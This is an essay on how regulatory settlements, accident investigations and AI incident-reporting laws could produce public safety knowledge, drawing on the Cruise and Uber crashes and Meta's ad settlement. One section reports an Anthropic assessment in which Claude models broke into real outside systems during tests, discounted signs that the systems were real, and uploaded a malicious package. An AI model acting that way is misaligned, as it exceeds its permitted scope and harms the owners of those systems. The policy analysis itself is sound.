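The payments add up to about $2.1 million, a small sum for General Motors. Cruise lost far more in other ways. California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, the state said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and about a month after the crash it recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*. It also dismissed executives and cut about a quarter of its staff,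 as Claims Journal (2024) reports. The case probably deterred concealment quite well, since it gave rivals good reason to tell regulators everything after a crash. As with Boeing, though, honesty towards regulators wouldn't fix the product.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* recounts that the car stopped, "resumed movement" and dragged the pedestrian, but it gives no reason. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had broken the rules on crash reports, and the order contains no admission. For at least two years, Cruise had to send NHTSA regular reports on its software updates, its cars' traffic violations and the measures it used to assess safety. Engineers elsewhere could have learned from those reports, but the order doesn't require anyone to publish them. Cruise soon had little left to report, because General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, less than three months after the order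 took effect.

The order left open a separate case in which NHTSA was examining the cars themselves. That case concerned allegations that the cars might not be cautious enough around pedestrians in the road, according to a letter from NHTSA (2023) to Cruise.

In the DPA, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It promised to run a safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors every year for three years. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, also writes in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the car tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian, because its detection system hadn't detected the person underneath it.

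### Why the car moved

Ten months earlier, in January 2024, Cruise had published a much better explanation in a report it commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent as an appendix. Cruise also filed the report and appendix with the California utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

Exponent traced the movement to two errors. After a collision, the software used its latest tracking data to decide which part of the car the object had hit. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the tracking data wrongly placed her beside the car, so the software recorded a side collision. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but it was supposed to stop in the outermost lane after this kind of side collision.

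The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software's map mislabeled the edge of that lane. The software therefore didn't accept the place where the car had stopped, and the car drove on. If either the collision data or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was. It stopped when the trapped pedestrian caused a wheel to slip, which put the car into a restricted mode.

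Exponent's account leads to better tests than the prosecutors' does. An engineer who had read only the prosecutors' account might add a sensor under the car. After reading Exponent's, the engineer would also check how the software locates an impact and whether a map error can make a car keep driving after a crash.

To investigate what Cruise had told officials, Quinn Emanuel's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They found that more than 100 employees had known of the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators on 3 October. Cruise had planned to play a full video and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging in those meetings.

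The company's own law firm concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted a charge that included an intention to influence the investigation. Prosecutors therefore obtained an acknowledgment of intent that the law firm hadn't provided, although Cruise may have accepted the charge partly to avoid a trial.

Exponent's analysis has weaknesses too. A commentary from Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law, notes that the analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and had no mandate to review the company's overall safety systems or culture.

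In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both reports and drew safety lessons that neither report was written to provide. The pedestrian had walked across the Cruise car's lane before the human driver hit her. The Cruise car accelerated for the whole 2.6 seconds she was in its lane and more than doubled its speed, because the software predicted that she would leave the lane in time. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

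Koopman also disagrees with Exponent about whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. According to Exponent's summary, the car may not have been able to, and a human driver probably couldn't have. Koopman cites figures from the same analysis to argue that immediate braking would have prevented the impact. The pedestrian landed about 21.5 feet ahead of the car, which was travelling at 18.4 mph. Hard braking on a dry road would stop a car at that speed in about 13 feet, which leaves a third of a second to react. A computer might react that fast, though few people could. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to judge a driverless car by what people can do or by what its makers say it can do.

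Koopman's most practical suggestion is that a car that has probably hit a person shouldn't move again unless someone in the remote control centre approves. In this crash, staff there connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see that it was already pulling over.

Koopman describes the Cruise car as in effect "forgetting" a pedestrian, which resembles how Uber's software discarded a woman's earlier positions. The NTSB had published its explanation of the Uber fault almost four years before the Cruise crash. We can't conclude that Cruise ignored it, because Cruise's software lost track of someone who had just tumbled off another car, which is a different and harder problem. But even an excellent public account may not help another company find a similar fault in its own software.

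### Why Cruise published

Under disclosure theory, we would expect Cruise to stay silent unless officials required or rewarded disclosure. Officials did some of both. Cruise needed to win back its permits, and a judge at the California utilities regulator had ordered it to attach Quinn Emanuel's report to its request for approval of a settlement. Federal prosecutors also said they agreed to the DPA partly because Cruise had investigated itself thoroughly and published the findings.

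So enforcement contributed indirectly to the technical account, even though the settlement papers hardly contain one. But Cruise still chose the engineers and withheld parts of their analysis as confidential business information.

| Document | What happened? | Why? | How often? | What changed? | Evidence that it works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's settlement with the family (2018) | No | No | No | No | No |
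| NTSB report on Uber (2019) | Yes | Yes | Partly: 37 earlier crashes and incidents, but no rate for this fault | Yes | Partly: Uber's simulation |
| Exponent's analysis (2023) | Yes, with redactions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Quinn Emanuel's report (2024) | Yes | Only why Cruise failed to inform officials | Partly: first pedestrian injury in over five million miles | Management; further changes proposed | No |
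| Koopman's paper (2024) | Yes | Yes, with wider causes | No | Changes proposed | No |
| California utilities settlement (2024) | Through Quinn Emanuel's report | Only through Exponent's appendix | No | No technical change | No |
| NHTSA consent order (2024) | Yes | No | Partly: four other crash reports needed more detail | Crash reporting | Reports to NHTSA only |
| DPA (2024) | Yes | In one sentence | No | Compliance programme | Reports to prosecutors only |

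Only the NTSB report at least partly answers all five questions. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the Cruise settlements, which dealt with what the company told officials, not how its cars drove. But that choice of focus is part of the problem, because concealment, like deception in the FTC's cases, is easier to prove than a bad design.

### How the NTSB separates causes from blame

The NTSB can't fine a company, recall its cars or take away its permits. Its rules describe an investigation as having "no formal issues and no adverse parties". An engineer who explains a mistake to the NTSB is therefore not talking to the agency that decides the punishment, although police and regulators may be investigating the same crash.

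Companies take part in these investigations as parties. They contribute engineers and data, but the NTSB doesn't let lawyers or insurers represent them. This gives investigators access to people who understand the equipment. Uber handed over its recordings of the whole trip and played back what the sensors had detected. But investigators also come to depend on the companies, and Volvo and Uber each ran the simulation that made its own system look good.

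The public docket, an online file of the evidence, makes that dependence less worrying, because an engineer who doubts the final report can look up the evidence behind it. For example, the docket includes the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a 16-page factual paper by the group that examined Uber's software.

US law also bars anyone from using an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over that accident, which removes part of a company's reason to keep quiet. Courts can still generally admit the investigators' factual reports, but claimants can't use the NTSB's own conclusions about the cause.

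### What the NTSB can't do

The Uber investigation took a lot of work for one crash. Investigators inspected the car, returned to the road at the same time of night to test how far a driver could see, and measured where the operator had looked over almost 39 minutes. No agency could do this for every wrong answer from a chatbot. The NTSB already investigates only a small selection of road crashes.

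The NTSB also can't make anyone follow its advice. NHTSA (2020) replied to the Uber recommendations within three months, but a regulator can reject recommendations it has to answer. After a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB sent recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration. Shepardson (2026) reports in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that the NTSB judged the response unacceptable for 11 of 33. One of those 11 was to require a system that could have warned the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision.

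This weakness comes from keeping investigation separate from enforcement. If the NTSB could order changes, it would have more influence over regulators, but companies would have more reason to treat it as an opponent.

### An NTSB for AI?

As of early December 2026, the United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for AI in general. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported in September that experts were calling for a new federal investigative agency after AI models broke out of their test environments. In November, after a series of technology outages, members of both parties in Congress proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

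A board like this could borrow the NTSB's public docket and its separation from enforcement, but its technical work would be harder. Uber's system recorded its classifications under readable labels, such as "vehicle" and "bicycle", so the NTSB could list them moment by moment. A chatbot's logs show what the user typed and what the model answered, but contain no similar list of reasons for the answer. Investigators would have to experiment on the model, for example by changing one part of the conversation at a time and seeing when the dangerous answer disappeared.

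Investigators would need to experiment on the version of the model involved in the failure, but the developer may have replaced it by the time anyone complains. An AI investigation board would therefore need the power to make a company preserve that version, along with its instructions and safety filters.

The board would also have to choose its cases differently. A fatal crash is hard to miss, and each one may justify an investigation. A chatbot might give the same bad advice to thousands of people, most of whom never report it, so the board would have to search a large sample of conversations to learn how common the failure was. The NTSB never established how often Uber's software lost a pedestrian's history without the car hitting anyone, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

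## What AI incident records and reporting laws add

Outsiders can study the Uber crash in unusual detail. One researcher used the official reports and press coverage to identify 24 sources of risk, from technical faults to company culture. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) treats that study as an exception, because most AI incidents have no published official investigation. People who want to know what went wrong usually have to start from newspaper articles.

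Researchers and volunteers collect those articles in public databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counts 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026 in three of the main ones. If no AI company ever settled, the public would still have these databases, along with companies' warnings to investors, judges' opinions, and whatever companies report by law or by choice.

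### What press reports leave out

The AI Incident Database, one of the three, was inspired by aviation's shared accident records, which helped make flying safer. But aviation investigators can take the aircraft apart, while journalists writing about a chatbot usually can't see the training data, the hidden instructions or the logs. They can quote the dangerous answer and ask the company for comment. Press reports therefore tend to answer the first of the five questions and few of the others.

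Since 2023 the database's editors have also tried to record how the companies respond. Richards and colleagues reviewed 962 incidents and found 48 with at least one report that the editors had tagged as a response. Only five of the 163 tagged reports were official statements that a developer or user of the AI had volunteered. (The paper also gives the total as 64, but only 163 fits its finding that 97 percent of the reports were not such statements.) One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch. The companies promised to learn and improve, but didn't explain what they had learned or would do differently.

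More often, a company answered a journalist's question by blaming somebody else. When an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust the model. Such adjustments might help explain the errors, but nobody can check that without the hospital's settings.

Press reports are also a poor guide to how often AI fails. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that the number of recorded incidents depends on how readily people report them and how many people use the AI, as well as how often it does harm. Suppose a database lists 20 chatbot incidents one year and 40 the next. If chatbot use tripled and the press covered the same share of incidents in both years, the rate of harm fell by a third.

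Their own test case shows that a company's logs can reveal far more incidents than press reports do. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm by a US user who had sought support. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but their estimate of the number of conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. The 2025 entries included a statement by OpenAI about its users, which presumably accounts for most of that increase.

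### What happens after an incident

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined how companies, officials and victims responded to 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, another press-based database. They identified ten kinds of response in a sample of 200 incidents, then used a language model to look for them in the whole set. The table gives seven of the ten.

| Response | Incidents | Share |
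|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% |
| Fine, prosecution or other punishment | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the AI's design | 112 | 11% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| End of a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

The exact figure for compensation, which includes settlements with victims, is 6.13 percent, but the model disagreed with human coders 13 percent of the time, so the figure is less precise than it looks. It is probably also too low, because the press can't report secret settlements and lawsuits take years. For example, Xiao and colleagues list Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI as a lawsuit, and the company settled it more than a year after the period their data covers.

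Design changes matter more for learning. LinkedIn, for example, reduced bias in an algorithm that predicted names by adding more diverse names to its data, a repair another company could copy. But companies usually make such changes at their own discretion and without outside oversight, so the public seldom finds out whether they worked.

Regulators rely partly on companies to monitor their own products. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) looked for public signs of this monitoring in 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2020 to 2026. They compared the incidents with nine provisions of the EU's AI Act, its data protection law (the GDPR), and a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST. Their software searched the reports for keywords and used details such as how each incident was discovered.

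In 77.1 percent of the incidents, the paper found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires once a high-risk product is in use. It calls this non-compliance, but the missing evidence doesn't show that anyone broke the law, because the EU adopted the Act only in 2024 and journalists have little reason to mention a company's monitoring programme. In 57.5 percent of the incidents, someone recalled, suspended or withdrew a system, usually after the harm.

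Outsiders discovered 456 of the 480 incidents. Mumtaz and colleagues found at least partial evidence of monitoring in 87.5 percent of the 24 that companies discovered themselves, against 5.3 percent of the rest. The comparison is partly circular, because their software counted how a company discovered an incident as a sign of monitoring. The share that outsiders discovered is probably inflated too, because newspapers don't report the faults that companies find and quietly repair. Other developers may most want to read about those repairs.

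### What investors and judges get to see

Companies listed in the United States must warn investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these warnings with 1,901 incidents, each involving at least one company that had filed reports before and after the incident. A language model sorted the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, and human coders checked samples.

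In half of the incidents (950), the company never disclosed the type of risk involved. In 845, it disclosed the risk both before and after the incident, and in 99, only afterwards. Companies disclosed the relevant risk in 67 percent of the cases where a system malfunctioned, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2 percent of those involving harms to society such as disinformation.

Even the 67 percent overstates how much companies disclose, because a general warning that the company's AI may produce inaccurate information can count as a match. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases. They have begun to warn of more risks, and the share of incidents without a matching warning fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in early 2026. But companies don't have to explain a failure in a warning to investors, and private companies don't have to file one. OpenAI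 is private, and the databases link it to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

In seven cases, the company had disclosed a risk before the incident and then stopped disclosing it. In four of those, it stopped after a lawsuit was settled. This makes sense for investors, because a settled claim no longer threatens profits, but a rival with the same fault in its product would still benefit from the warning.

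Judges' opinions cover a different selection of failures. For *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) collected 559 US federal opinions issued up to April 2026 in which AI played a part in the dispute. A language model classified most of them, and the researchers checked 50. In 217, the issue was the use of AI in legal work, such as a litigant writing a court filing with AI. Of the other 342, 135 concerned intellectual property and only 22 discrimination or bias.

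Discrimination accounts for about 6 percent of the court cases, compared with 15 percent of the entries in the AI Incident Database. (Yu and Hutson give 4.69 percent, using a different total.) Safety failures and limitations make up about a quarter of the database and have no clear counterpart in the court categories. People can sue only over harms that the law recognises, and a near miss usually gives nobody a claim.

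The opinions also contain little detail about the technology. In 136 of the 342, the judge described the system only in general terms, such as "AI-enabled". Some cases end before anyone examines the cause. In *Force v. Facebook*, an appeals court held that a law protecting online platforms barred claims over content linked to terrorist attacks, so it never decided whether Facebook's recommendation algorithm had caused harm. Yu and Hutson searched for the term "artificial intelligence", so they may have missed opinions that mention only an "algorithm". They also could not have found cases that settled before a judge wrote an opinion.

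### What companies have to report

A law can require the company to report a failure, so disclosure doesn't depend on a journalist's access. The table compares the main reporting duties in the United States and the European Union.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office, or a public safety authority in urgent cases | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
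| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator | No duty to publish the reports | Starts in 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health or property, violations of fundamental rights | 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and critical infrastructure | National authorities | No duty to publish the reports | Planned for August 2026; in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main high-risk rules |
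| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | No duty to publish the reports | Duty began in August 2025 |
| US order on automated-vehicle crashes | Crashes on public roads with automated driving in use at the time or just before | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for many minor ones | NHTSA | Data on each crash, with some details withheld | Issued in 2021, relaxed in June 2025 |

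SB 53 covers only developers of the most advanced models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager to kill himself would probably not qualify.

The reports are also short. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, they must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The law doesn't require them to include a cause, an error rate or proof of a repair. Members of the public can also file reports, which could help if a company misses an incident or chooses to ignore it.

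Other developers won't see the reports, which the law exempts from public records requests (bill text published by Sidley). Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). From 2027 the emergency office will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of them each year (McGuireWoods, 2025). If that summary lists three losses of control, engineers at other companies will learn that such incidents happen but not what to test for.

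There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how someone stole a model could help someone else steal one, and companies may be more candid with an office that doesn't publish what they write. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) also describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy, and officials can use confidential reports for that. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it's unclear what will follow from a report.

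California may require more. In November 2026, a state report recommended expanding incident reporting and requiring independent testing throughout a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature hasn't passed these recommendations.

The EU's rules cover many more kinds of AI, including systems used in hiring and medicine, and a single death can trigger a report. But reports on high-risk systems and reports on general-purpose models go to different authorities. Mengesha and colleagues point out that no one is required to combine them or share them with the public.

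The order on automated vehicles gives outsiders the most information. NHTSA publishes a report of each crash, so rivals can look for patterns, though companies can ask it to withhold their descriptions of crashes as confidential. The data don't include the miles each company drove, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates from the data alone. The data also depend on honest reporting, and Cruise omitted the dragging from two crash reports it filed under this order.

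### Anthropic's report on its own models

Companies sometimes publish more than the law requires. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

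This answers the first question and much of the second. Anthropic blamed both the configuration and the models, which it judged had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Another developer can act on both findings by checking that its test systems have no route to the internet, and by planting clues that a target is real to see whether the model stops. It still wouldn't know what in the training made a model reckless.

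Readers can't calculate a rate from the four incidents without knowing in how many tests a model had the same opportunity. A company can easily show that it has closed an internet connection, but showing that a model would now stop on its own takes new tests, preferably by outsiders. An account written within weeks of the incidents can't show that the improvement lasts.

A company that investigates itself also decides what to include. Anthropic's report of four cases leaves out another that UK government testers reported. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four, but outsiders would need the full logs to check that. A company may also leave out what its managers knew, whether staff had warned them, and what the break-ins cost the systems' owners.

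Even so, the public probably learned more from this report than it would have from SB 53. A break-in that injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion of damage generally isn't reportable under that law unless the model deceived its developer. Anthropic may have had practical reasons to publish the report, since the owners of the affected systems could have disclosed the break-in first.

### Gaps that a settlement could fill

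A regulator with a case against one company can get logs, test results and engineers' explanations that journalists can't. It could therefore establish why a failure happened and how often, and a settlement could make the answers public if the company agreed to that in negotiations. The regulator wouldn't have to wait for 50 deaths, and it could deal with private companies that file nothing with the SEC.

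Settlements can't replace the other records, though. A regulator needs a legal claim, so settlements will probably miss many of the harms that court opinions also miss, such as disinformation that hurts society in general. A settlement with one developer can't show how common a fault is across the industry. To measure that, regulators would need reports from many companies, with figures on how much people use each product.

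The hypothetical pharmacy chatbot shows where a settlement would help most. SB 53 would almost certainly not cover it, and the chain's filings might contain a sentence about inaccurate AI. A newspaper could report that a child was in hospital after a wrong dose, but only someone with access to the 40,000 logged answers could find the other 519 errors.

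## Settlement terms that would produce usable safety knowledge

A regulator that obtains a company's logs still has to negotiate for permission to share what it finds in them. The US Department of Justice partly secured that permission in 2022, when Meta settled a case about housing advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. That settlement is the best existing model for AI cases, though a regulator copying it would want to fix several flaws.

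### Meta's housing advertisements

Nearly six years before the settlement, the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Facebook let advertisers hide housing ads from African Americans and other groups. Facebook promised fixes. In an earlier settlement, reached in March 2019 with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, it modified a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that outside researchers tested the modified tool and found it still biased.

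In June 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice sued Meta over its algorithms as well as the options it gave advertisers. The department alleged that Meta's software used characteristics such as race and sex to help decide which members of an advertiser's audience would see an ad, according to its *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*. A landlord who asked to reach everyone in a city might therefore reach mostly white residents without knowing it. Meta settled the same day. In the department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied all wrongdoing, agreed to pay $115,054, the legal maximum, and promised to build a system that would reduce the disparities.

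The two sides hadn't yet agreed on how much reduction was enough. If they couldn't agree on targets, the settlement would lapse at the end of the year, and the department said it would then take Meta to court. This gave Meta a good reason to offer numbers that the department could accept. The two sides announced the targets in January 2023.

The targets use a measure called variance. For each ad, Meta compares each group's share of the views with its share of the eligible audience, adds up the differences and halves the total. When calculating the eligible audience shares, Meta gives more weight to people who saw many ads of any kind in the previous 30 days, because someone who rarely opens Facebook can't see many housing ads. Suppose the eligible audience for a housing ad is 60 percent white, 20 percent Black, 15 percent Hispanic and 5 percent other, and those groups account for 70, 14,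 12 and 4 percent of the views. The differences are 10, 6, 3 and 1 percentage points, so the variance is 10 percent.

By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance for race at 10 percent or less in at least 81 percent of housing ads with more than 1,000 views. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The target for sex was 91.7 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The consultancy Guidehouse checked the results every four months. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, and the department accepted the choice. The table compares Guidehouse's first published report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), with its fifth, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

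| Share of ads (over 1,000 views) with a variance of 10% or less | Target, January to April 2023 | Result | Target, May to August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Estimated race | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |

Meta sometimes met its targets narrowly. Guidehouse reported that in late 2023, 81.3 percent of ads with at least 300 views met the limit for race, against a target of 80.1 percent.

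Guidehouse's results matched Meta's exactly, but this offers limited reassurance because Guidehouse started from totals that Meta had supplied. Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it tested Meta's method on invented user data. Meta adds random noise to its figures to protect privacy, and in 30 runs on the same invented data, the noise caused one ad's variance to range from 2.9 to 26.3 percent. On average, the noise made Meta's results look worse than they were.

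### Testing the repair from outside

Imana and colleagues checked the repair without special access. They placed each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switched on Meta's system, and once unlabelled. They used ads for things like golf and hair products because Meta rejects unlabelled housing ads. They tested 36 pairs, with audiences from North Carolina's public voter records. At $20 per ad, the advertising would have cost about $1,440.

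In all 18 tests of race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. The researchers had to estimate the makeup of the eligible audience from the average audience of the adjusted ads, so they could have missed an error that affected all of those ads equally. But the system did make the audiences much more similar for ads that the researchers expected to attract very different people.

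With the system on, ads reached about 10 percent fewer people, and advertisers paid about 12 percent more to reach the same number. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw it less. The settlement allows this drop in reach because it sets no target for how many people see an ad. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women have equal shares of the views.

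Meta could also have met the target for race while ignoring the largest 19 percent of ads. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, which Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in for housing ads, the largest 19 percent had 79 percent of the views. This shows that the terms left a loophole, but it isn't evidence that Meta used it.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which it had no binding targets. When the researchers ran the hair-product ad with no label, 60 to 65 percent of its audience was Black. The figure was 43 to 44 percent when they labelled it as a housing ad and 55 to 60 percent when they labelled it as a job or credit ad. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the system changed the ad's audience much less where Meta had no binding targets.

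The scheme did not cover education ads. A civil rights group has sued Meta over them in Washington, D.C., and the court refused to dismiss the case in July 2025, according to *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025). Brody formerly led the legal team that developed the lawsuit.

Court oversight of the housing settlement was due to last until 27 June 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists five Guidehouse reports, the last covering the months to August 2024. The department last updated the page in January 2025. The reports cover about 20 of the 42 months between the system's launch and the settlement's planned end. The page doesn't show whether Meta kept meeting its targets or whether the agreement ran its full term. The settlement's reporting terms required Meta and Guidehouse to send their reports to the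 department but didn't require anyone to publish them.

The penalty was tiny for Meta, but the settlement gave the public a defined measure, numerical targets and 20 months of results, which outsiders could use to find the flaws in the repair. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advertiser's budget between groups. This method reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

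### Findings on the cause

Guidehouse measured the disparities but didn't explain them. A settlement should also require the company and the regulator to publish an agreed account of what failed and why, in enough detail for another developer to test for the same fault. That would answer the first two of the five questions.

The closest legal precedent is the statement of facts in a DPA, but prosecutors write it to support a charge. The account of the crash that accompanied Cruise's DPA gave the technical cause in one sentence. Meta's settlement contains a small version of the term, which required Meta, if it missed its targets, to explain the "likely cause" and the steps it would take to Guidehouse and the department. A regulator could extend that duty to the original failure and require the company to publish its explanation.

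The risk of lawsuits is probably a bigger burden on a company than the engineers' time, and it is the company's best reason to refuse. Daily Journal's *The Secret Life of Corporate Monitors* (2014) describes a 2009 case in which a judge let a private suit go ahead, relying on an NPA that the device maker Stryker had signed. The risk has limits, though. In 2010 an appeals court held that a company's admissions in a DPA proved that it had defrauded the government, but not that the fraud had injured the person suing.

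A settlement can state that the findings aren't an admission of liability, but it doesn't bind injured people who haven't signed it, and a judge would still decide what a jury may see. Only a legislature could keep the findings out of damages suits as firmly as US law keeps out the NTSB's reports. Even then, claimants could demand the company's logs and hire their own experts.

That protection would be unfair if it left an injured family paying an expert to rediscover what the regulator already knew. So the law should protect findings only when the settlement also compensates the people the company knows it has hurt. They would get their money sooner, and the company would have less to fear from publication.

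### A monitor who can test the product

A monitor with enough access could answer all five questions, but the public often can't read the answers. HSBC had a monitor under a 2012 deferred prosecution agreement over money laundering and sanctions. When a customer asked to see the monitor's report, the trial judge ordered a redacted version released. The appeals court reversed the order in 2017, and the report stayed sealed.

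The insurer AIG had a monitor in the years before its $182.5 billion bailout, and a reporter asked a court for the monitor's reports. An appeals court refused in 2013, partly because the trial court had neither chosen nor supervised the monitor. But after Apple lost an antitrust trial over e-book prices, the court appointed a monitor, whose reports went into the public court file with some redactions. They included complaints that Apple had limited the monitor's access to its staff and documents.

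The AIG and Apple cases suggest that the order should have the court appoint the monitor and require the monitor to file a public version of each report. Otherwise, anyone who wants to read the reports may have to sue for them and will probably lose.

Publication won't help engineers much if the monitor can check only paperwork. Veronica Root Martinez, a Duke law professor who has proposed public reporting on how monitorships turn out, makes this point in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. She observes that most monitors are still lawyers and former prosecutors, even when the failure was in engineering, and suggests teams with a mix of skills. Meta's settlement is a useful precedent because it required the reviewer to have expertise in algorithmic fairness.

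Florida may soon have to decide what an AI monitor should do. Its attorney general, who has accused OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting at Florida State University, wants a new law for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, these companies would face heavy fines, have to pay victims, and be overseen by monitors. If the law doesn't require technical skill and public reports from the monitors, Florida could spend a lot of political effort on oversight that teaches other developers nothing.

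Monitors are expensive. Gallo and colleagues estimate the direct cost at about 2 percent of a company's net income, and they found a clear fall in violations only while the monitor was there. Monitoring under an AI settlement could cost much less if the monitor tested one product for one kind of failure instead of examining the whole company.

A harder problem is that employees may be less frank with a monitor whose report their company's opponents can read. Dan Ray, who monitored two companies, told the Daily Journal that both were anxious to keep the reports from shareholders who might sue. To deal with this, the monitor could write a confidential report for the regulator on what employees said and who made which decision, and a public report that answers the five questions about the product.

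### Results before and after

The company should have to run the old and new versions of its product on the same cases and publish both results. This answers the third and fifth questions. It also fills a gap in Guidehouse's reports, which begin after Meta switched on its system and so can't show how large the disparities were before. Imana and colleagues had to run their own ads to get a comparison.

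This term would probably add the least to a company's costs, because a company that has repaired a product should be testing it anyway. But the company may improve its test results instead of the product. A chatbot can avoid every dosing error by refusing to discuss medicines, much as Meta's system narrowed the gaps between groups while reaching fewer people. The order should therefore also require the company to measure how useful the product remains, for example by counting the safe questions that the chatbot refuses to answer. Outsiders should write some of the test questions after the company has finished the repair, so that the company can't tune its product to them.

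### Later failures

A repair that works today may stop working when the company replaces the model. For as long as the order lasts, the company should publish later failures of the same kind and how many answers it checked to find them. Regulators already require similar reports for their own use. Meta, for example, had to tell the department every four months how many housing ads its software had missed and how many other ads it had mistaken for housing ads. Regulators can also publish such reports incident by incident, as NHTSA does with its crash data.

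A company that has to publish the failures it finds has an incentive to stop looking. The order can deal with this by fixing in advance how many answers are checked and having an outsider choose the sample. Suppose an outside pharmacist checks 2,000 random answers about children's doses every three months. If the old error rate of 1.3 percent returned, the pharmacist would find about 26 errors. But at the rate measured after the repair, 12 errors in 40,000 answers, the pharmacist would usually find one or none, which is too few to show whether the rate had doubled. The company should therefore also report any wrong dose that it knows put someone in hospital, even if the answer wasn't in the sample.

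### Logs that researchers can use

A settlement should require the company to keep the faulty version of the product and the logs of its answers, and to let qualified researchers study them. The researchers could recheck the company's error count and look for causes that the official account missed. ProPublica's early discovery is a reason to expect that outsiders will find things that companies and regulators don't. Meta's settlement helps outsiders a little by requiring Meta to keep its active housing ads in a library that anyone can search.

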